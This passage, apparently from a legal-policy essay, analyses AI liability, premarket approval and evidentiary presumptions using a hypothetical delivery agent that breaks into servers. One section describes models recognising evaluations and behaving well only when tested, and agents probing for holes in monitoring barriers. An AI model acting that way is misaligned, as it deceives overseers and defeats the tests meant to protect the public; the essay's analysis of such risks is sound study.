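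Victims of a catastrophe are more likely to have a public investigation to rely on. The bill therefore removes the burden of proving fault for the claimants who can expect the most outside help, while people with small claims, who have no such help, must still prove it. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit strict liability to extreme danger than as a way to help claimants when evidence is hidden from them.

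### A developer that cannot pay

The bill's threshold also limits strict liability to losses so large that the developer may go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability gives a developer worse incentives than negligence in those cases. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage.

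Suppose the developer is worth $900 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so under strict liability its expected loss is the same for both releases:

0.01 × $900 billion = $9 billion

It will therefore choose the more dangerous release for any extra profit at all. Under negligence, a safer choice might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Suppose the chance of that is 30 percent after the safer release and 10 percent after the riskier one:

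| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to others | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under strict liability | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under negligence | $6.3 billion | $8.1 billion |

Negligence now gives the developer a $1.8 billion incentive to choose the safer release. The riskier release adds $40 billion in expected damage, but a developer that could earn an extra $2 billion from it would still choose it. Strict liability also does better when a precaution makes the disaster less likely rather than less severe. Halving the risk to 0.5 percent would save this developer $4.5 billion.

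Ramakrishnan's second example shows how far each rule falls short. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and it can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected damages if always liable | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
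| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including expected damages. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. That is true of the advanced programme if the developer is confident that courts will accept it as reasonable care, because the developer then pays $50 million and no damages. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but it costs $200 million even if it guarantees that the developer never pays damages, so the developer would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

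Weil would address this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for extreme risks while they still have money. Hyperdimensional is more sceptical, arguing that managers tend to put such risks aside regardless of the legal penalties. It suggests that a collective insurance scheme, like the federally supported one for American nuclear power, may be a long-term solution.

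### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies liable when AI agents hack into computers. Existing law may offer no clear answer on liability for such hacks, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Hawley announced the plan on 29 September, saying it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The two senators had introduced the legislation by 1 October (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

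Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The agent's operator would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

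This is liability for fault, not strict liability, because the server's owner would still have to identify a missing safeguard and show that the developer should have known what the agent could do. The owner would need the developer's records to prove either point. Under the "should have known" standard, a developer at least could not escape liability by not testing its agent.

The bill might help claimants most with the kinds of loss they can recover. The existing hacking law counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss. That could help the database owner in Ramakrishnan's example, who has investigation costs but no damaged data.

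Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to go further at a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September. Roll Call reports that he supported strict liability for AI developers and warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for people. But most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, a position closer to President Trump's than to Hawley's.

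Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents. The server's owner is such a third party. The owner's gain would depend on whether the final bill only confirms that developers owe strangers a duty of care or also removes the need to prove breach.

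A discussion draft is published for comment, and Trahan would still have to introduce this one as a bill. If the bill did not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

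## Premarket approval: proving safety before release

A lawsuit can begin only after harm has occurred. Under premarket approval, the maker of a product must show a regulator that the product is safe enough before selling it. The maker carries both burdens of proof, because the product stays off the market if the maker offers no evidence or fails to convince the regulator. If such a rule had covered the delivery agent, its developer would have had to present tests for break-ins before any delivery firm could use it.

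Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives the developer a reason to run the tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If a developer never ran a test, discovery cannot produce its results, but a regulator can withhold approval until the developer runs it.

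### What the maker of a high-risk device must show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes by risk. New devices in Class III, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval under a 1976 law. The maker must submit every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that it knows about or should know about, including unfavourable ones. It must also describe the device's components, how it works and how it is made, and supply the proposed label.

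The maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective when people use it as the label directs. The FDA weighs probable benefits against probable risks, so a dangerous device can pass if the patients' alternatives are worse. The FDA once allowed a heart pump for children under a special procedure for rare conditions, although fewer than half of the children using it survived.

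The FDA can refuse approval if the evidence or manufacturing methods are inadequate, or if the label is misleading. It can also demand further studies, restrict who may use the device and withdraw approval. The maker generally needs permission for any later change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Most devices that need FDA review go through a less demanding process, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no new kind of safety question. According to figures the Supreme Court has cited, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average application for premarket approval and 20 hours on an average 510(k) submission. In 2005 it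 granted premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through 510(k).

The 510(k) route would suit AI developers, who could compare each model with its predecessor. But the comparison is reassuring only if the older product is safe, and that product may have reached the market by comparison with an even older one. A series of small differences can add up to a product that no one has fully reviewed. A new model may also have abilities its predecessor lacked, such as breaking into servers, and a regulator would most want to test those.

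Some medical software is subject to FDA review because it is opaque. Evans and Pasquale explain in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that a 2016 statute lets the FDA regulate software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment if its developer does not intend doctors to be able to check the basis for the recommendation. If doctors can check it, Congress leaves the matter to them and their professional regulators. A developer can therefore avoid FDA review by making such software explainable.

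### When approval blocks a lawsuit

FDA regulation may make it easier to sue a software developer. Evans and Pasquale argue that state courts will probably treat software as a product if the FDA does, which would allow product liability claims. But approval can also prevent claims, depending on the statute.

Charles Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery after a balloon catheter burst while his doctor was using it to widen an artery. The doctor had inflated the catheter beyond the limit on its label. Riegel sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law over the catheter's design, manufacture and labelling. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the 1976 law forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict against an approved design would impose such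 a requirement, so the claims failed. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had reached the opposite result for a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA had found the part equivalent to an older one but had never decided that its design was safe.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, which entered an artery and caused gangrene. She lost her forearm, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label did not warn clearly enough against that method of injection. Wyeth argued that it was not liable because the FDA had approved the label, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Congress had not passed a clause for prescription drugs like the one applied in *Riegel*, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting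 for permission. For the FDA's approval to protect it, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning.

Suppose a regulator had approved the delivery agent. Under a law like the one in *Riegel*, the owner of the wiped server would probably have to prove that the developer broke a condition of the approval, for example by releasing a different version from the one it tested. That would send the owner back to the developer's records. Under a law like the one in *Wyeth*, the owner could still argue that a careful developer would have done more than the regulator required. (The developer might then cite its compliance as a defence, which the next section covers.)

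The case for keeping lawsuits is stronger when a regulator cannot learn much before release. The Court observed in *Wyeth* that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) extends this reasoning to AI. Sharkey wants the FDA to shift its emphasis from approving AI products to monitoring them after release, and would rely on product liability to produce information about risks while regulators work out what to require.

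### Proposals to license AI

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm. Developers of the most dangerous kinds would need the agency's approval, and to get it they would have to show that the algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. The requirement on misuse goes beyond American medical device law, which forbids the FDA from interfering when doctors use an approved device for purposes it wasn't approved for.

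In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that a high-risk AI system be presumed unlawful until its developer justifies it. The developer would first assess the system's risk and, if it was high, apply to a regulator for approval. The developer would have to show, among other things, that the system was not discriminatory, unfair or inaccurate.

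This rule could have changed a case like *Mobley v. Workday*. The developer of a high-risk hiring tool would have to convince a regulator that the tool treated groups fairly before any employer used it, whereas Workday could keep its bias tests from the claimants. But the developer is also the first to rate the tool's risk, so a tool wrongly rated low-risk might never reach the regulator. Random checks on those ratings would help catch such errors.

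Critics object mainly to delay. The commentary *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the economy, and that approval favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and long waits. The delay argument is strongest for general-purpose models, because a regulator worried about one use would hold up all the others. It is weaker for a hiring tool, which an employer can usually do without for a few months.

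Licensing also raises a constitutional question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any system that licenses them.

### Where AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval workable for drugs and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI, without supporting either side outright. A drug regulator knows what it is approving, because a molecule stays the same after approval. It knows many of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. It can also see which companies are running trials.

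An AI model is harder to define because users can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator might approve the model behind the delivery agent and never learn that a delivery firm had given the agent passwords. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators may therefore want to approve what deployers do as well, but deployers often lack the expertise and access to test a model properly.

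AI can also do harm before anyone applies for approval. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone can steal an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that applied only to release would not have covered the attack. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. The regulator would then be involved earlier but have less evidence, because the model would not yet exist.

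Regulators would also struggle to check the tests. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell find no similar oversight of AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish studies once it can no longer withhold approval. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for new drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

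Some conditions favour premarket approval for AI. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and training takes so much computing power that a regulator might detect it. Drug companies have a reason to be honest with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. The same should be true of AI developers, which release new models far more often.

### Three million clean trials

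Approval depends on what tests can prove. Suppose the developer runs the delivery agent n times and it never breaks into a server. If the true rate of break-ins is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, it gives these limits:

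| Trials with no break-in | Upper limit on the break-in rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even a perfect result in the 400-run test from the earlier section on causation would therefore prove very little. Showing that the break-in rate is below one in a million tasks takes about 3 million trials without a break-in, or about 4.7 million if one occurs. Even that rate may be too high, because the agent could still break into ten servers a day if customers gave it 10 million tasks daily.

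A regulator that required this test would also turn away many agents that met its standard. An agent that breaks in once in 2 million tasks is twice as safe as the regulator requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 million trials without a break-in. An agent that breaks in once in 10 million tasks has a 74 percent chance.

Software can be tested millions of times, which is an advantage over drugs. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of a particular side effect can rule out only rates above about one in a thousand. But this calculation, known as the rule of three, assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and tests of AI systems can violate both assumptions.

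A developer might produce 3 million trials by changing the names and addresses in 1,000 basic tasks. If the agent responds the same way to every version of a task, the test has only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000.

**Changed use.** Suppose the agent never had passwords during testing, but customers provide them in 1 percent of real tasks. If it breaks into a server in one of every thousand of those tasks, its overall rate is

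0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the limit that the clean trials appeared to establish. More trials without passwords would not reveal the problem.

**Updates.** The 3 million trials test only one version of the agent. A developer that updated it every week and repeated the full test would need 156 million trials a year. It could run fewer if it had good evidence that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, but small changes to a model can have unexpected effects. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make them without a new application. This works best for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance.

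**Models that recognise tests.** Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do this by detecting emissions tests, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could already tell tests from real use much better than chance.

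If the agent recognised 90 percent of its trials as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 300,000 would be evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit would rise to one in 100,000. If it recognised all 3 million, the clean results would be no evidence about real use. The regulator would not know how many trials the agent had recognised. It could ask the developer to replay real tasks, or to look inside the model for signs that it had detected the test, but neither method is certain to work.

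### Safety cases

Test results alone may prove little, so a regulator could ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people.

The developer of the delivery agent might begin with the claim that the agent will not break into strangers' servers while booking deliveries. It could support this with three narrower claims:

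- The agent can connect only to a list of approved addresses.
- It receives passwords only for the systems it needs.
- A separate monitor stops it if it tries to get around these limits.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a review of the network settings or an attempt by outside experts to defeat the monitor, so the regulator can challenge each claim separately. A delivery firm that wanted to remove the list of addresses would also know that the argument would not cover its use of the agent without the list.

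Combining safeguards can reduce the number of trials a developer needs, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If the agent attempts a break-in once in a thousand tasks, and the barriers independently fail once in a thousand attempts, the rate of successful break-ins is one in a million tasks. The developer could support each of the two figures with about 3,000 clean trials, though its confidence in the combined rate would be somewhat below 95 percent. However, a capable agent might attempt a break-in only when it has found a hole in the barriers, and then the true rate could be close to one in a thousand.

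*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. If a model can recognise tests, this weakens the trustworthiness argument most, because that argument relies on the model's good behaviour. It weakens the control argument less, because the developer can test the controls on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them.

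A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was already safe. A regulator would need staff with the time and skill to look for weak points that the developer has little reason to emphasise.

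A safety case would be valuable evidence for an injured person if a court ordered its disclosure. It would list the precautions the developer was relying on, so the server's owner could ask which one had failed. It would also explain how each precaution was supposed to prevent a break-in, which would help the owner prove causation as well as breach.

### Washington's position in late 2026

The United States has no general approval requirement for AI models, but officials have reviewed models before release and forced two off the market. The main measures and proposals of 2026 place the burden differently:

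| Measure | Who must prove what | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Developers need not prove anything; they may let the government test a model | Not under this order |
| Export-control order of 12 June | No public proof from the government; Anthropic had to resolve its concerns | It did, after release |
| Senate draft, September | Developer shows reasonable precautions if the commerce secretary asks | Yes, subject to a challenge in court |
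| Amodei's proposals, November | Developer assesses the risks and outsiders test the model | Yes, including during training |

The executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which ones qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

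*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The server's owner therefore could not find out whether the government had tested a particular agent or what the results were.

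The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but this does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company complied by shutting off both models for everyone.

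Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the technique exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had evidence they could not share. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

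Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases. That may or may not describe the government's standard fairly, but without a published standard, Anthropic did not know what it had to prove. A device maker, by contrast, knows that it must give reasonable assurance and that the FDA will weigh benefits against risks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and thought it in some ways worse than a formal one, because the government had published no reasons and offered no appeal.

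A proposal under negotiation in the Senate would put more of this into law. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would carry the burden of proof, but only when the secretary asked. Nobody had yet settled what "reasonable" would mean.

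The government could also block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Rozen's earlier report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The burden of proof in court could matter as much as the power to block models. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, the rule would resemble premarket approval. If the government had to prove that the model was dangerous, it would face some of the same difficulties as a claimant, though its auditors would help.

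The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on the clause's wording, developers could cite *Riegel* to argue that it also bars injury suits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have a stronger and more predictable veto. In June he proposed rules modelled on aviation, under which frontier models would have to pass technical tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts this plan, which would let the government block or reverse a release, with OpenAI's proposal for an evaluator that could not block anything.

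Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) extends the idea to the period before release. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Rules on training and internal use could cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

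Such a regime might still not cover the delivery agent. A draft bill from Anthropic applies only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A developer could convince a regulator that its agent would not cause a disaster on that scale and still show nothing about the chance of a $400,000 break-in.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

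## Presumptions that favour the developer

A legal rule can also make it harder for an injured person to prove a case. Federal approval of a product can block a claim, as it did for Charles Riegel. A presumption in the developer's favour is milder because the claimant can rebut it, but only if they can get the evidence. The difficulty of getting that evidence has been a problem in England's criminal courts, which presume that computers work properly.

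### Section 69 and the Post Office

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial to prove that the computer was reliable. They had to show that nobody had used it improperly, that it had been operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, described the old rule in a February 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

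Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. That left courts with a common-law rule, which the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes: they presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* reports that the Law Commission had claimed this arrangement "would work fairly".

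Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, had asked the Law Commission for the change. The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting without having to prove that Horizon worked.

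Subpostmasters who blamed Horizon needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records, and subpostmasters saw little more than their own branch's accounts. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* says such difficulties are often insurmountable when a large institution operates the system.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* finds that employees of both organisations knew that bugs in Horizon Online, the system's second version, produced "illusory" gains and losses. Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes the Inquiry's finding that senior and junior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the first version could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the system's data was accurate.

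The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that the authorities had prosecuted about 1,000 people and only 50 to 60 of them had avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Parliament quashed convictions en masse with an Act passed on 24 May 2024.

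A computer system can be reliable in general and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system for a year. Theft causes real shortfalls at 50 branches, and software errors create false ones at another 50. The system is right about 99.5 percent of branches, but prosecutors look only at the 100 where it reports a shortfall, and half of those reports are false.

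It is unclear whether section 69 would have prevented the convictions. The UK government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption could not stop someone from misleading a court. Section 69 was also fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee might have given similar testimony about Horizon, but the defence could then have questioned that witness about known errors without first having to find an error itself.

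### Attempts at reform since Horizon

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, then withdrew it and proposed a narrower one in March. The March amendment would have abolished the presumption but, according to Parallel Parliament, still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

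The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, opposed it. She estimates in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026) that prosecutors rely on some computer evidence in 90 percent of criminal cases. She argued that most of it is uncontroversial, such as security-camera footage, but that defence lawyers could demand proof every time. In a rape case that depended on social media messages, she said, the police might have no power to make a foreign company vouch for its system. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who campaigned for the subpostmasters, had argued earlier that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

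Levitt promised to seek new court rules that would require more disclosure when computer evidence could decide an issue, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), lists no change on computer evidence. Even if the committee adopts the draft, the presumption will remain.

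Levitt also explained that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working accurately. So the presumption puts only a burden of production on the defendant. But in an exchange recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how someone could raise the issue without proper access to the system. More disclosure would solve this problem only if it came early enough for the defendant to find the fault.

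### What carries over to civil claims

Section 69 applied only to criminal trials, and the proposed rules would also apply only to them. Parliament had already dropped a similar requirement for civil cases in 1995. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so a party relying on a computer record never has to prove the record's accuracy beyond reasonable doubt, even after the other side raises an issue about it.

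But civil claimants may find it easier to get evidence. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued together and obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon's errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. A single claimant with a modest loss could hardly have paid for that investigation.

The presumption covers whether a computer's records are accurate, not whether a developer took care. Suppose the delivery agent's log shows that the delivery firm told it to delete the server's data. The developer could ask an English court to presume that the log is accurate, and the server's owner would have to give some reason to doubt it. Even if the court accepted the log, the owner could still argue that a well-designed agent would have refused the instruction.

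Knowing that an AI system was "operating correctly" is also less useful than knowing the same about a till, because a chatbot can run exactly as its developer built it and still invent a fact. A court could reasonably presume that the chat log records the chatbot's answers, but it should not presume that those answers were true.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Under English law, the claimant starts with the burden of proving that an AI developer failed to take care, although there is no presumption that the developer took care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the group (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement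 is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that this position changed little from the consultation draft, although the final version expands on some points, including duties of care that a business cannot delegate.

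According to HSF Kramer's summary of the draft, a loss generally stays with whoever suffers it unless there is a contract or negligence. The main exception is strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the taskforce thought the Act unlikely to cover AI software that is not part of a physical product. The server's owner would therefore probably have to prove negligence.

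On causation, the draft distinguishes missing evidence from the opacity of AI itself. If someone destroyed the relevant records or never gathered them, a court might assume what they would have shown. If science cannot establish the cause, a court might extend a rule from asbestos cases that requires a claimant to prove only that the defendant materially increased the risk. Either approach could help the owner. But the asbestos rule is a limited exception, and an owner deciding whether to sue over $400,000 could not count on a judge to extend it.

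In the draft, the taskforce also thought it very unlikely that a developer would usually be responsible for someone else's deliberate misuse of its system. But it expected courts to be slow to accept the argument that an AI system's self-taught behaviour breaks the chain of causation. It expected them to rely heavily on expert evidence and industry guidance when deciding whether a developer had taken care.

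### Following a standard as evidence of care

American courts also treat industry standards as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) survey decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. They find that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case and that breaking one is rarely enough to prove liability. Their sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported decisions, but the pattern recurs across different technologies.

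If the developer of the delivery agent followed a published security standard, a court would ask whether the standard was meant for developers or for the businesses that use agents, and whether it covered break-ins. A standard about protecting customers' passwords would be little evidence that the developer had protected strangers' servers. The court would also consider what people knew when the developer released the agent, and whether a qualified expert could explain the standard reliably. The judge could exclude the standard if it might mislead the jury.

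The owner can also use standards. If a standard recommends that agents connect only to approved addresses, that recommendation is evidence that the precaution was feasible.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially reluctant to treat AI standards as safe harbours, meaning rules that protect a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. Most safety standards build on years of accidents and engineering experience, but organisations are writing AI standards before much of either exists. Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will keep the final decision unless a legislature expressly takes it away.

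### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature tried a limited version in its 2024 AI Act. The Act required developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. There would be a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken that care if it met the Act's specific duties, such as giving deployers information about the system's data and limitations.

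The Act did not list the evidence that could rebut the presumption. The state might have rebutted it by showing, for example, that a developer had filed every required document but ignored a large disparity in its own tests. A separate defence covered developers that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk-management framework, but they had to prove that they qualified.

Colorado's presumption applied only when the state attorney general sued, and individuals could not sue under the Act. The attorney general could demand a developer's documentation. So the only party that had to rebut the presumption had the power to obtain evidence, a power the subpostmasters had lacked.

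The presumption never took effect. Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law centres on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. It drops both the general duty of reasonable care and the presumption.

Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, introduced that year, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

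A claimant could have rebutted that presumption, most plausibly by showing that the developer had misled the certifier, abandoned a safeguard after certification or ignored a new danger. But the developer or the certifier would have held nearly all the evidence needed to show this.

Texas product liability law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that complied with the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government. The first route is more useful to an outsider because an expert can criticise a published standard without seeing the manufacturer's files.

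Hurwitz and Lu note that under the EU's AI Act, systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to meet whichever of the Act's requirements those standards cover. In a damages claim, this could make it harder for the family with the lost photo archive to show that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule. The family could still rely on the directive's other grounds for presuming a defect.

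### Are safe harbours worth it?

A claimant has to prove breach even without a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The presumption matters most when the malfunction is the claimant's main evidence. A jury might ordinarily infer carelessness from the delivery agent's break-in, but if the law presumes that a certified developer took care, the judge may require more evidence before letting the jury consider the case.

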